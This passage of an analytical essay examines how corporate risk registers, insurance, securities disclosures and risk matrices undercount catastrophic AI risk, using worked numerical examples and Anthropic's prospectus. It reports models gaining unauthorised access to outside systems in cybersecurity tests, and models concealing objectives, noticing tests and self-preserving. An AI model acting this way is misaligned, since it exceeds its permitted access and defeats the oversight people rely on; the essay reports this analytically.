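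The safeguard is an excellent investment for society but a poor one for the owners. A risk manager who correctly multiplies the firm's own loss by its probability will recommend against it. The safeguard removes a 0.25% yearly chance of the owners losing everything, so they would break even only if they had $20 billion to lose (0.25% of $20 billion is $50 million).

A company that counts only its own losses has a weak reason to prevent a ruinous accident, and no reason to reduce the damage if the smaller loss would still ruin it. Suppose a different safeguard left the probability of an accident unchanged but cut the harm from $100 billion to $50 billion. It would be worth $250 million a year to society and nothing to the owners, since either amount would ruin the firm. Any risk register whose top impact score stands for the ruin of the company also treats the two losses as equal.

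Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a firm that cannot pay what a court orders is partly immune to the court's judgment. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that such people and firms have too little reason to take care or to buy liability insurance. This happens even when they aren't reckless, because somebody else bears most of the loss.

The owners' expected loss could be below $10 million, because the example ignores that victims may be unable to prove what harmed them and that the largest catastrophes might leave nobody to sue. It also leaves out reasons for managers to be careful. They can lose their careers over an accident, and most would be horrified to cause deaths, whatever the cost to the firm. In a global catastrophe, they and the owners could die too. A register that scores finances, reputation and mission does not record these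 motives, though they are real.

A frontier developer is also much richer than the firm in the example. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. On paper it could pay for a $100 billion accident, although it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Owners with that much at stake would spend $50 million on the safeguard.

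But the gap returns when the harm is larger. The US Department of Transportation values the prevention of one death at more than $13 million, so an event that killed a million people would do about $13 trillion of harm. If the developer has $1 trillion of equity and the probability is still 0.5% a year, halving that probability would be worth $32.5 billion a year to society but only $2.5 billion to the owners. They would turn down a safeguard that cost $10 billion a year, even though it would be worth more than three times that to society.

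After the 2008 financial crisis, Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, criticised enterprise risk management on broader grounds in *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009). He argued that companies had an impoverished idea of risk appetite because they treated it as a fixed limit to compare each risk against. In his view, it emerges from a continuing argument inside the organisation, about values as much as numbers. He also argued that enterprise risk management stops at the boundary of the firm, so it gives a poor picture of how one firm's failure spreads to others.

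The firm in the example could have the kind of risk appetite that Power criticised. If its board had set a limit of $20 million in expected yearly losses, the owners' $10 million would fall within it, and nobody would have to discuss the other $490 million. Power's essay is an argument about why risk management failed at banks, and it doesn't measure how many companies set their risk appetite this way.

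### Can insurance raise the limit?

One remedy is to require the firm to insure against the full $100 billion. An insurer would have to charge at least $500 million a year to cover its expected payments, but could charge as little as $250 million if the firm installed the safeguard. The firm would then spend $50 million on the safeguard to save $250 million on premiums. LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, uses fire insurance to illustrate the general argument. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours. Its owner has little reason to pay for that protection, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains from every house that does not burn.

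This works only if someone compels the firm to buy the policy. Owners who expect to lose $10 million a year will not voluntarily pay $500 million for cover that mostly protects strangers. The insurer must also be able to tell whether the safeguard works, which is difficult because many controls for advanced AI have not been in use for long.

Insurers can run out of money as well. In the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, in October 2026, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Insurance would raise the amount of harm at which the firm's losses stop, but harm beyond the insurers' combined capacity would again cost neither them nor the owners anything.

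American insurers are reducing their exposure to AI. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a press report cited in the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The think tank objects that insurers are withdrawing cover when they could have set safety standards for AI.

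The news site Semafor is more hopeful and points to insurance against cyberattacks. Insurers lost heavily on these policies in the 2010s because they had little history to base prices on, but they adapted by raising premiums, narrowing coverage and using models based on data. The same approach may work for chatbot errors and data leaks, which will produce plenty of claims. It is much less likely to work for a catastrophe, because insurers would need to set the price before the first claim.

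Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even an ordinary loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. The fictional insurance company relied on this type of promise when it listed "supplier covers legal costs" as its control for copyright claims, but the promise protects it only up to the amount the supplier can pay.

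### What companies tell their investors

Risk registers are private, but companies with publicly traded shares in the United States must describe their main risks every year in a Form 10-K, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The SEC asks for the material factors that make an investment in the company speculative or risky, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Companies therefore have to report a risk of harm to other people only if that harm could affect investors.

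Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, studied how these reports treat AI. They collected more than 30,000 annual reports for 2020 to 2024 from over 7,000 companies and searched them for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot". The search produced about 110,000 matches. The researchers checked a random 385 by hand, and only two were unrelated to AI.

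The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk section rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI there but not in the section that describes their business. Many firms that hardly use AI, or do not consider it central to their work, evidently decided it could still hurt them.

The researchers read 444 sentences on AI risk from the 2024 reports of 50 companies to find out what the companies were worried about. The sample included the ten largest American technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that mentioned AI as a risk for the first time that year but did not describe it as part of their business. Two researchers labelled every sentence independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

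Legal risks such as new regulations, compliance costs and lawsuits came up most often. Competitive risks, such as falling behind rivals or spending heavily on AI without a return, came next. Many companies also mentioned harm to society, but often in general terms. The large technology companies tended to attribute it to other people's misuse of AI and seldom to their own products.

For harm to society, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a detailed list of AI risks from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One item on that list is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human values, which is close to misalignment. The item does not appear in the published table of mentions, which implies that none of the 50 companies mentioned it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues do not state this explicitly, but they do say that no company disclosed dangerous AI capabilities.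 The sample included Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which train large general-purpose models.

The most common item in the table, with 27 of the 50 companies, is "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". This is weak evidence of widespread concern about catastrophe, because the researchers' examples are cyberattacks and fraud, and a company worried about hackers would have received the same label as one worried about mass death.

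Fifty companies are too few to show that no public company had mentioned misalignment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were still private in 2024. The Conference Board's *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) is more recent but covers only large companies. It found that 72% of them disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. These disclosures were still mainly about risks to the companies themselves, and the most common concern was damage to reputation.

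### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus is a much harder test of how this kind of disclosure handles catastrophe, because the company says that AI could be catastrophic. To sell shares to the public for the first time, a company must file a Form S-1, which contains a prospectus for investors. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. Risk takes up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

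ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the filing's one-sentence passage on existential risk. In it, Anthropic reports concerns, "both within our organization" and among researchers, regulators and others, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. The danger would be greatest if people misused or weaponized such systems, or if the systems copied themselves or operated with little supervision. Anthropic gives no probability in this sentence and doesn't say whether it shares the concerns.

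The company is more direct about misalignment, telling investors that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" because of misalignment with human intentions, badly specified objectives or self-preserving behaviour. Nolan quotes another passage about Anthropic's own use of Claude, which writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly performs research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result.

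That last admission matters because a company cannot reliably score a risk it is losing the ability to measure. The prospectus, however, lists it as one of many things that could reduce the value of the shares. ABC News describes the whole risk section as a set of scenarios that could hurt the company's reputation, business, financial condition and results. The table gives five examples from Ortutay's account and EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

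| Subject | What could go wrong | Harm to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid progress | Safety measures fall behind the models' abilities | Intervention by regulators, damage to reputation |
| AI that helps develop AI | New models outrun the company's ability to evaluate them | An adverse effect on the business |
| Another developer's model | It causes a serious safety incident | Public backlash and sweeping regulation |
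| A catastrophic incident | It harms customers and the public | Liability, regulatory costs, loss of trust |
| Safety testing | Anthropic delays or withholds a model to test it further | A weaker competitive position |

The prospectus treats harm to the public as a cause of harm to Anthropic's own business, which is the risk it discloses. In the last row, even a safety precaution is a threat to the company. Under Guide 51, an accident is a source of risk and extra testing is a way to reduce it, but under ISO 31000, with profit as the objective, both the accident and the testing are risks.

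Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, makes a similar complaint in the opinion article *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026). Chakravorti finds that the prospectus covers catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents, all as possible harms to Anthropic. It even lists the company's openness as a risk, because its public statements about AI risk could become evidence against it in court.

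Anthropic did not choose this format. A month before the filing, a small news site called The State of AI pointed out that securities law treats the worst outcome as financial. It predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputation and liability, and would speak less bluntly about human extinction than some of its own researchers had. The first prediction was right, but Anthropic also put the words "existential risks to humanity" in front of investors, though no rule clearly required it to.

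A prospectus covers investment losses, so it cannot record how much worse extinction is than bankruptcy, because a shareholder loses the whole investment in both cases. A prospectus alone therefore does not show that a company cares only about its shareholders. But a company that based its internal risk register on its prospectus would bring the same limitation into its own decisions.

### SpaceX under the same rules

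SpaceX is a useful comparison because it owns xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, and sold shares to the public five months before Anthropic did. Ortutay counts 38 pages of risk factors among the more than 250 pages of SpaceX's prospectus, and those 38 pages also cover its rocket launch business.

In April 2026, Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters saw a draft filing in which SpaceX warned investors about investigations into sexually abusive images that xAI had created and spread. The victims were the people in the images, but the draft presented the risk as one to SpaceX, which could lose access to some markets. SpaceX made the filing public the following month, and Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, described unvarnished disclosures about a wide range of legal and regulatory risks around Grok.

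SpaceX appears to have said much less about catastrophe. The news site Axios, in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes, which would mean that SpaceX did not. Both companies train frontier models and answered the same legal question in the same year, so the difference suggests that the law lets a company decide whether investors need to read about a catastrophe its product could cause.

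The length of a risk section is weaker evidence. Mills reports 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta's original filing, but the second-longest section in the comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Companies have a reason to list every danger they can think of, because an investor who loses money may sue over one they left out.

### Candid or prosaic?

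Most press accounts treated Anthropic's prospectus as extraordinary. Mills calls it "an unusually candid warning", and Nolan says it contains perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company about to sell shares. But Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, thinks it played down the danger "quite a lot". He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

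The two sides apply different standards. The journalists compare Anthropic with other companies that have sold shares, and by that standard it was candid. For example, it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills recounts that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. The disclosure is far more specific than the stock phrases that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found in many of the annual reports they read.

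Mowshowitz compares the prospectus with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, estimates a greater than 10% chance that AI kills humanity within ten years. The prospectus's sentence about concerns that unnamed people have raised is much milder than those estimates.

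Mowshowitz's argument is convincing on existential risk, since the sentence reads as he describes it, but less so on misalignment. Anthropic told investors that misalignment might become harder to measure as its models improve, which is not usually true of an ordinary technical problem. It also told them that models may notice when the company is testing them, which it called a significant limitation on its ability to assess their safety. However, Anthropic presented its models' unauthorised access during cybersecurity tests as less than full misalignment, because it reported no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

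Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, and its shares rose on their first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors may have disbelieved the warnings or thought the likely profits were worth the risk. They may also have reasoned that refusing to buy the shares would not make them any safer from a global catastrophe.

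### Do charters and impact assessments widen the count?

Defenders of corporate risk management can reply that many companies now consider losses beyond their own. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for an impact assessment that covers society. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that the company has to balance its shareholders' interests with the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

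At the firm with $2 billion of equity, an impact assessment would put the $100 billion in writing, where managers would at least see it, but the firm's own criteria would still determine whether it affected the decision. A public benefit charter would go further, because it clearly allows the directors to spend $50 million on a safeguard worth $5 million to the owners.

Whether the directors spend the $50 million depends on how much weight they give to other people. Of the safeguard's yearly value of $250 million, $5 million goes to the owners and $245 million to everyone else. If the directors value a dollar of harm to outsiders at *w* dollars, the safeguard is worth (5 + 245*w*) million dollars to them. This exceeds its $50 million cost only if *w* is above about 0.18. A duty to balance interests doesn't specify *w*, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty.

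Some evidence suggests that Anthropic gives real weight to harm to outsiders. It has warned investors that it may delay, restrict or cancel a model for safety reasons, even if this weakens its competitive position. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety. But he also reports that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic would pace its development only if the rest of the industry did the same. A firm that buys the $50 million safeguard alone has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and a charter that binds only one of them cannot fix that. In September 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for pacing frontier AI development.

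Anthropic's spending on safety is hard to judge from outside. The Straits Times reports that the prospectus gives no figure for it and describes the returns as unclear. Earlier in September, the company had said that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in a sample week. The worked example would predict unclear returns, because most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who will never pay the company for it.

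Anthropic answers that the market will reward reliable and secure AI. This is plausible for the kinds of safety that customers can observe. A bank will pay more for an agent that does not leak its records. If safety features brought the firm in the example another $45 million a year in profit, its owners would break even on the safeguard. But the bank has little reason to pay for a lower chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

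Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people whom their conduct materially affects. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" on how the company's products could harm everyone else. It would draw on a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam, which records who was harmed in each case. His examples include people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI.

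Such a statement would correct the main fault of the prospectus by counting harm to outsiders even when the company never had to pay for it. But Chakravorti compiled his register from investigations, court cases, press coverage and technical reports, and he describes it as a record of people AI has already harmed. A permanent loss of human control has no victims yet, so a company could report every harm of the kinds in his examples without mentioning that risk.

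## How risk scores shrink extreme outcomes

Even a company that counted every dollar of harm to outsiders would have to rank that harm against its other risks. Companies usually do this with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The fictional insurance company used the common five-by-five version when it multiplied two ranks from 1 to 5. Many companies also colour the cells green, yellow or red for low, medium or high priority.

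What a score means depends on the bands behind the ranks. The ones in this table are fictional.

| Rank | Likelihood in a year | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $100,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | 10% to 30% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 4 | 30% to 70% | $10 million to $100 million |
| 5 | Over 70% | Over $100 million |

Suppose a company estimates a 90% chance that its chatbot will make an error this year that costs $2 million. The company also makes the product from the earlier limited liability example, which has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The last row of the next table shows the same accident with ten times the harm.

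| Risk | Probability | Harm | Ranks | Score | Expected yearly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot error | 90% | $2 million | 5 × 3 | 15 | $1.8 million |
| Accident | 0.5% | $100 billion | 1 × 5 | 5 | $500 million |
| Accident, ten times worse | 0.5% | $1 trillion | 1 × 5 | 5 | $5 billion |

The accident's expected loss is almost 280 times the chatbot's, but its score is only a third as high. Making the accident ten times worse would add $4.5 billion to its expected loss without changing its score. Limited liability does not explain the accident's lower score, because even the owners' expected loss of $10 million a year is more than five times the loss from the chatbot.

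### Why multiplying ranks misleads

Part of the problem is that severity is capped, with every loss above $100 million getting a 5. Raising the cap would help only a little. If the company added more ranks, each starting at ten times the loss of the one before, the $100 billion accident would have a severity rank of 8 and a risk score of 8. To match the chatbot's score, it would need a severity rank of 15, which starts at a million trillion dollars, far more than the value of everything people own.

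Multiplying the ranks causes the rest of the trouble. Each step up the severity scale multiplies the harm by ten, so the rank works like a logarithm, which roughly counts the zeros in a number. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms: log(*p* × *H*) = log *p* + log *H*, where *p* is the probability and *H* the harm. If both scales rose in steps of ten, adding the ranks would keep risks in roughly the right order, but multiplying them would not reliably do so.

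*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that the car-safety standard ISO 26262 has engineers add ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, all on logarithmic scales. Krisper still finds it too easy to move a borderline case, because an engineer can measure exposure by how often a situation arises or by how long it lasts. That choice can change the rank, and with it the cost of developing the part.

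Krisper's more basic objection is that ranks only put things in order, so a severity of 4 is not twice a severity of 2. The product therefore depends on which numbers the company assigns to the ranks, even when the risks themselves stay the same. One numbering that Krisper lists runs from 0 to 4. With those labels, the chatbot error would score 8 and the accident would score 0, because the accident's likelihood rank would be 0. If the company instead labelled severity 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and left likelihood alone, the chatbot error would score 500 and the accident 10,000.

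### Cox's results and their conditions

In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is range compression, in which a matrix gives the same rating to quantitatively very different risks, as with the two versions of the $100 billion accident.

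Cox also showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper retells an example about fuel leaks, based on an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the top frequency rating, but the ten-pound leak gets the higher priority because each spill is worse. But over a week, the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much.

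A reversal of this kind can occur only when one risk is likelier and the other is more severe. If one risk is both likelier and more severe, it can never get the lower score, because neither of its ranks can be lower. Cox found that where frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that more frequent hazards tend to be milder, a matrix can be "worse than useless" and lead to worse decisions than random choice.

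A two-by-two matrix shows how that can happen. Suppose that probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, that anything above 0.5 counts as high, and that the two always add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it low. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it medium. Yet probability times severity is 0.14 for the first risk and 0.09 for the second. Under these assumptions, every risk rated low is larger than every risk rated medium, so a manager deciding which of two such risks is larger would do better to choose at random than to use the matrix.

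Real risk registers are rarely that neat, but one that lists both chatbot errors and loss of human control has the same general pattern of frequent small harms and rare enormous ones.

Cox then asked what could be saved. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains the answer for project managers. Cox set three modest rules for a coloured matrix:

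- Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell.
- A small rise in both probability and severity must not take a risk straight from green to red.
- Equal risks should get the same colour, as far as a grid allows.

Cox proved that a matrix obeying all three must have green cells all along its lowest likelihood row and its lowest severity column. The proof uses curves that join risks of equal size, meaning those with the same probability times severity. These curves slope downwards, so the curve for a small enough risk runs through the green corner cell and every other cell along both edges. Each of those cells therefore contains some risks as small as ones in the corner.

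A matrix that follows Cox's rules has to give the lowest priority to any risk in the lowest likelihood band, however severe, which is awkward for catastrophic risk. The theorem assumes that severity has a maximum, but the fictional bands set none. The cell for likelihood 1 and severity 5 therefore includes both a 0.001% chance of losing $200 million and a 0.9% chance of losing $1 trillion. The expected losses are $2,000 and $9 billion, so no single colour suits both.

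Cox's warning about budgets follows from the same compression. The safeguard that halves the accident's probability would save society $250 million a year but leave its score at 5. Cutting the probability of a chatbot error from 90% to 60% would save $600,000 and lower the error's score from 15 to 12, so a manager whose bonus depended on lower scores would choose to reduce chatbot errors instead.

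### From a million deaths to extinction in one category

Some scales used for AI also have an open-ended top category. *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a slide presentation to NIST by Thompson, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shows one with five levels. Level 4, "severe", covers large-scale loss of life below a million deaths. Level 5, "catastrophic", covers ">1M deaths or existential threat to humanity", or financial losses from $100 billion to beyond $10 trillion. Death tolls in level 5 can therefore range from one million to the entire world population of about eight billion, a difference of about 8,000 times.

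Aviation has a similar problem lower on the severity scale. Wolters Kluwer, an information company, points out that an example table from the International Civil Aviation Organization has no separate category for one or two deaths, so a user would have to group them with the loss of an aircraft and mass casualties.

The MIT scale comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). They asked 272 specialists in AI risk about 24 kinds of risk over the five years to 2030. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels, then saw the other experts' ratings and reasons and could revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025.

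If organisations took no additional measures against AI risk, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome. With "pragmatic mitigations" (cost-effective efforts by companies and governments), five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The estimate for misalignment fell by eight percentage points to 9%. MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against combining these figures into one overall probability because they overlap.

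The survey also produced a single severity figure for each risk. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, explains that the researchers multiplied each level, from 1 to 5, by its probability and added up the results. This treats the step from level 4 to level 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, and it hides differences at the top. Three risks tied for first place with a mean severity of 3.49:

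| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

A company that saw only the first column of numbers would think dangerous capabilities and false information were almost equally serious. Saeri and colleagues avoided this by publishing the probability of catastrophe separately, but a company whose risk register has only one number per risk would not do so.

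They acknowledge the scale's other defects. It covers ten kinds of harm, and those placed at the same level may not be equally severe. "Authoritarian lock-in" shares the top level with a million deaths, although they suggest it might be closer in severity to a hundred million. A $50 billion loss has no place on the scale, because "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. Thompson's slides close that gap by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

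The probabilities are also open to doubt. The participants were not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and each participant rated only risks in their own field. Even a company that accepted the highest figure would not rank the risk first. A 21.5% chance over five years is just under 5% a year if the risk is the same each year. In the fictional bands, that is a likelihood of 2 and a score of 10, below the chatbot's 15.

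### How people read a matrix

Cox's results are mathematical, and people reading a matrix might correct for the distortion. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments on how well the British public understands matrices. In total, 2,699 people compared imaginary flood risks on a scale modelled on the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, where each likelihood band is five times the one below.

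In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix got 7.60 of 18 comparison questions right on average, and people who read a short paragraph of text got 7.21. The difference was too small to rule out chance. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right scored slightly higher than those who read the text.

In the second experiment, half the participants saw ranks labeled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the last. The average score was 7.61 with the ordinary labels and 10.39 with the steeper ones. The steeper labels still led to higher scores when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer just by reading the new labels. Many people who see the numbers 1 to 5 therefore reason as if the steps were equal, even after being told otherwise.

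Using the steeper labels on both scales would make the $100 billion accident look even less serious next to the chatbot error. The chatbot error would score 625 × 25, or 15,625, and the accident would score 1 × 625, or 625. The accident's score would fall from a third of the chatbot error's to a twenty-fifth, because the new labels exaggerate the difference in probability and still understate the difference in harm. The participants in the experiments also saw only one or two risks at a time, and few had used a matrix before, so the results show that ordinary labels mislead beginners but not how a risk committee would behave.

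There is little evidence on whether risk matrices improve real decisions. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had tested this. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), Taggart and Wilke of Australia's weather bureau still describe a lack of objective methods for checking hazard warnings based on matrices, and say such warnings can be perverse.

### Averages that one event can overturn

Replacing scores with expected losses would put the accident above the chatbot error, but expected losses have a weakness when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few huge events account for most of the total. Deaths in wars and epidemics are heavy-tailed, while adult heights are not, since no one person can noticeably change the average height of a thousand people.

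The $100 billion accident is an extreme case. Its true average cost is $500 million a year, but no 20-year company record can give an estimate close to that. There is a 90% chance that the accident never happens in those 20 years, in which case the recorded average is zero. If it happens once, the recorded average is $5 billion a year, ten times too high.

Statisticians often describe heavy tails with a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest loss counted and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. When α is above 1, the average loss is α*m*/(α − 1), which is three times the smallest loss if α is 1.5, 11 times if it is 1.1, and 21 times if it is 1.05. An analyst with a short record of losses can easily confuse 1.1 with 1.05, which would nearly double or halve the estimated average. When α is 1 or below, the distribution's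 average is infinite. Real harm has a limit, because deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, but the estimated average then depends heavily on where the analyst sets that limit.

Catastrophic AI risk could well be heavy-tailed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) connects tail risks with complex systems in which feedback loops and cascading failures turn small faults into large ones. Nobody has the data to estimate the tail exponent α for AI. For a heavy-tailed risk, a company learns more from the probability that harm will exceed each of several levels than from any average.

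### Disagreement behind a single rank

A likelihood rank can also conceal disagreement among experts. Suppose two companies each consult a panel of ten. On the first panel, everyone puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 0.5%. On the second, nine experts say 0.01% and one says 5%. The average is about 0.5% in both cases, so both companies record a likelihood rank of 1. But the second company should ask the dissenter for evidence, because if the dissenter is right, the risk is ten times the average. If that company used the median, it would record 0.01%, and the dissenter's estimate would have no effect on the result.

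The survey suggests this kind of disagreement is common. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. On misalignment, some participants thought current systems could not have goals of their own, while others thought it might quickly become catastrophic. The published range for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, is the uncertainty in the panel's average, so it does not show how far apart individual experts were.

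Other groups give far lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though with a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. Because the groups differ in both people and definitions, it is hard to tell how much of the gap is real disagreement. A company could not examine that question using a scale that puts a million and 800 million deaths in the same category.

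The cutoffs between probability bands distort the scores further. If an expert raises their estimate of the accident's probability from 0.9% to 1.1%, its score doubles from 5 to 10, but if they lower the estimate a hundredfold, from 0.9% to 0.009%, the score stays the same.

### Rules for the top row and limits on probability

The simplest fix is to take the top severity row out of the ranking. A company could send every risk in that row to the board, whatever its likelihood, and split the row into levels for a million deaths, ten million deaths, a hundred million deaths and human extinction. Barrett and colleagues' list of factors could help the company decide which systems belong in the row. The row could become overcrowded, because people can imagine a way for almost any product to cause a disaster. A board with 60 catastrophes on its agenda would have little time for each, so the company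 would need to require a plausible chain of events before adding a risk to the row.

Aviation and nuclear power go further and set limits on probability. For large airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects any failure that would destroy the aircraft to have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Ziosi and colleagues stress that the regulator, not the manufacturers, chose the acceptable frequency.

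Regulators derived the airliner figure from past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. Nobody can test for that, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components, and the rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could destroy the aircraft.

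The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks for nuclear reactors of one accident with serious core damage per 10,000 years of operation and one large early release of radioactive material per 100,000. The fictional matrix can't be used to check whether a reactor meets either benchmark, because its lowest band covers everything under 1% a year. A reactor that met the core-damage benchmark would get the same rank as one that missed it by a factor of 50.

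Neil Thompson, one of the survey's researchers, said in MIT's press release that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks as high as the experts' estimates intolerable. His comparison holds for a single plant or aircraft type, but the survey asked about all AI everywhere. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met the American benchmark, there would be a core-damage accident somewhere about every 23 years. That is a yearly probability of roughly 4%, close to the survey's highest figure. However, most core-damage accidents would kill few people or none, while the survey's top level of harm starts at a million deaths.

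Some regulators also lower the limit as the number of deaths rises. They plot an F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people, and draw a line that the curve must stay below. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than one in 5,000 a year. If the limit falls tenfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, the limit for a million deaths would be one in 100 million a year. The regulator never meant its figure to be extended that far, but the calculation shows that such a line always accounts for a tenfold increase in harm, which a matrix does not always do.

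The same method works for financial losses. Krisper recommends a loss exceedance curve, which shows, for each amount, the probability of losing at least that much. To build one, analysts enter ranges instead of ranks and have a computer draw thousands of random combinations of values from those ranges. They then compare the curve with the company's risk appetite.

Setting an aviation-style limit for AI would be difficult. The FAA had an accident rate to start from, a rough count of the ways an aircraft could fail, and components with known failure rates. AI developers have none of these for loss of control. Most have instead adopted capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do.

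### Scenarios and quantitative models

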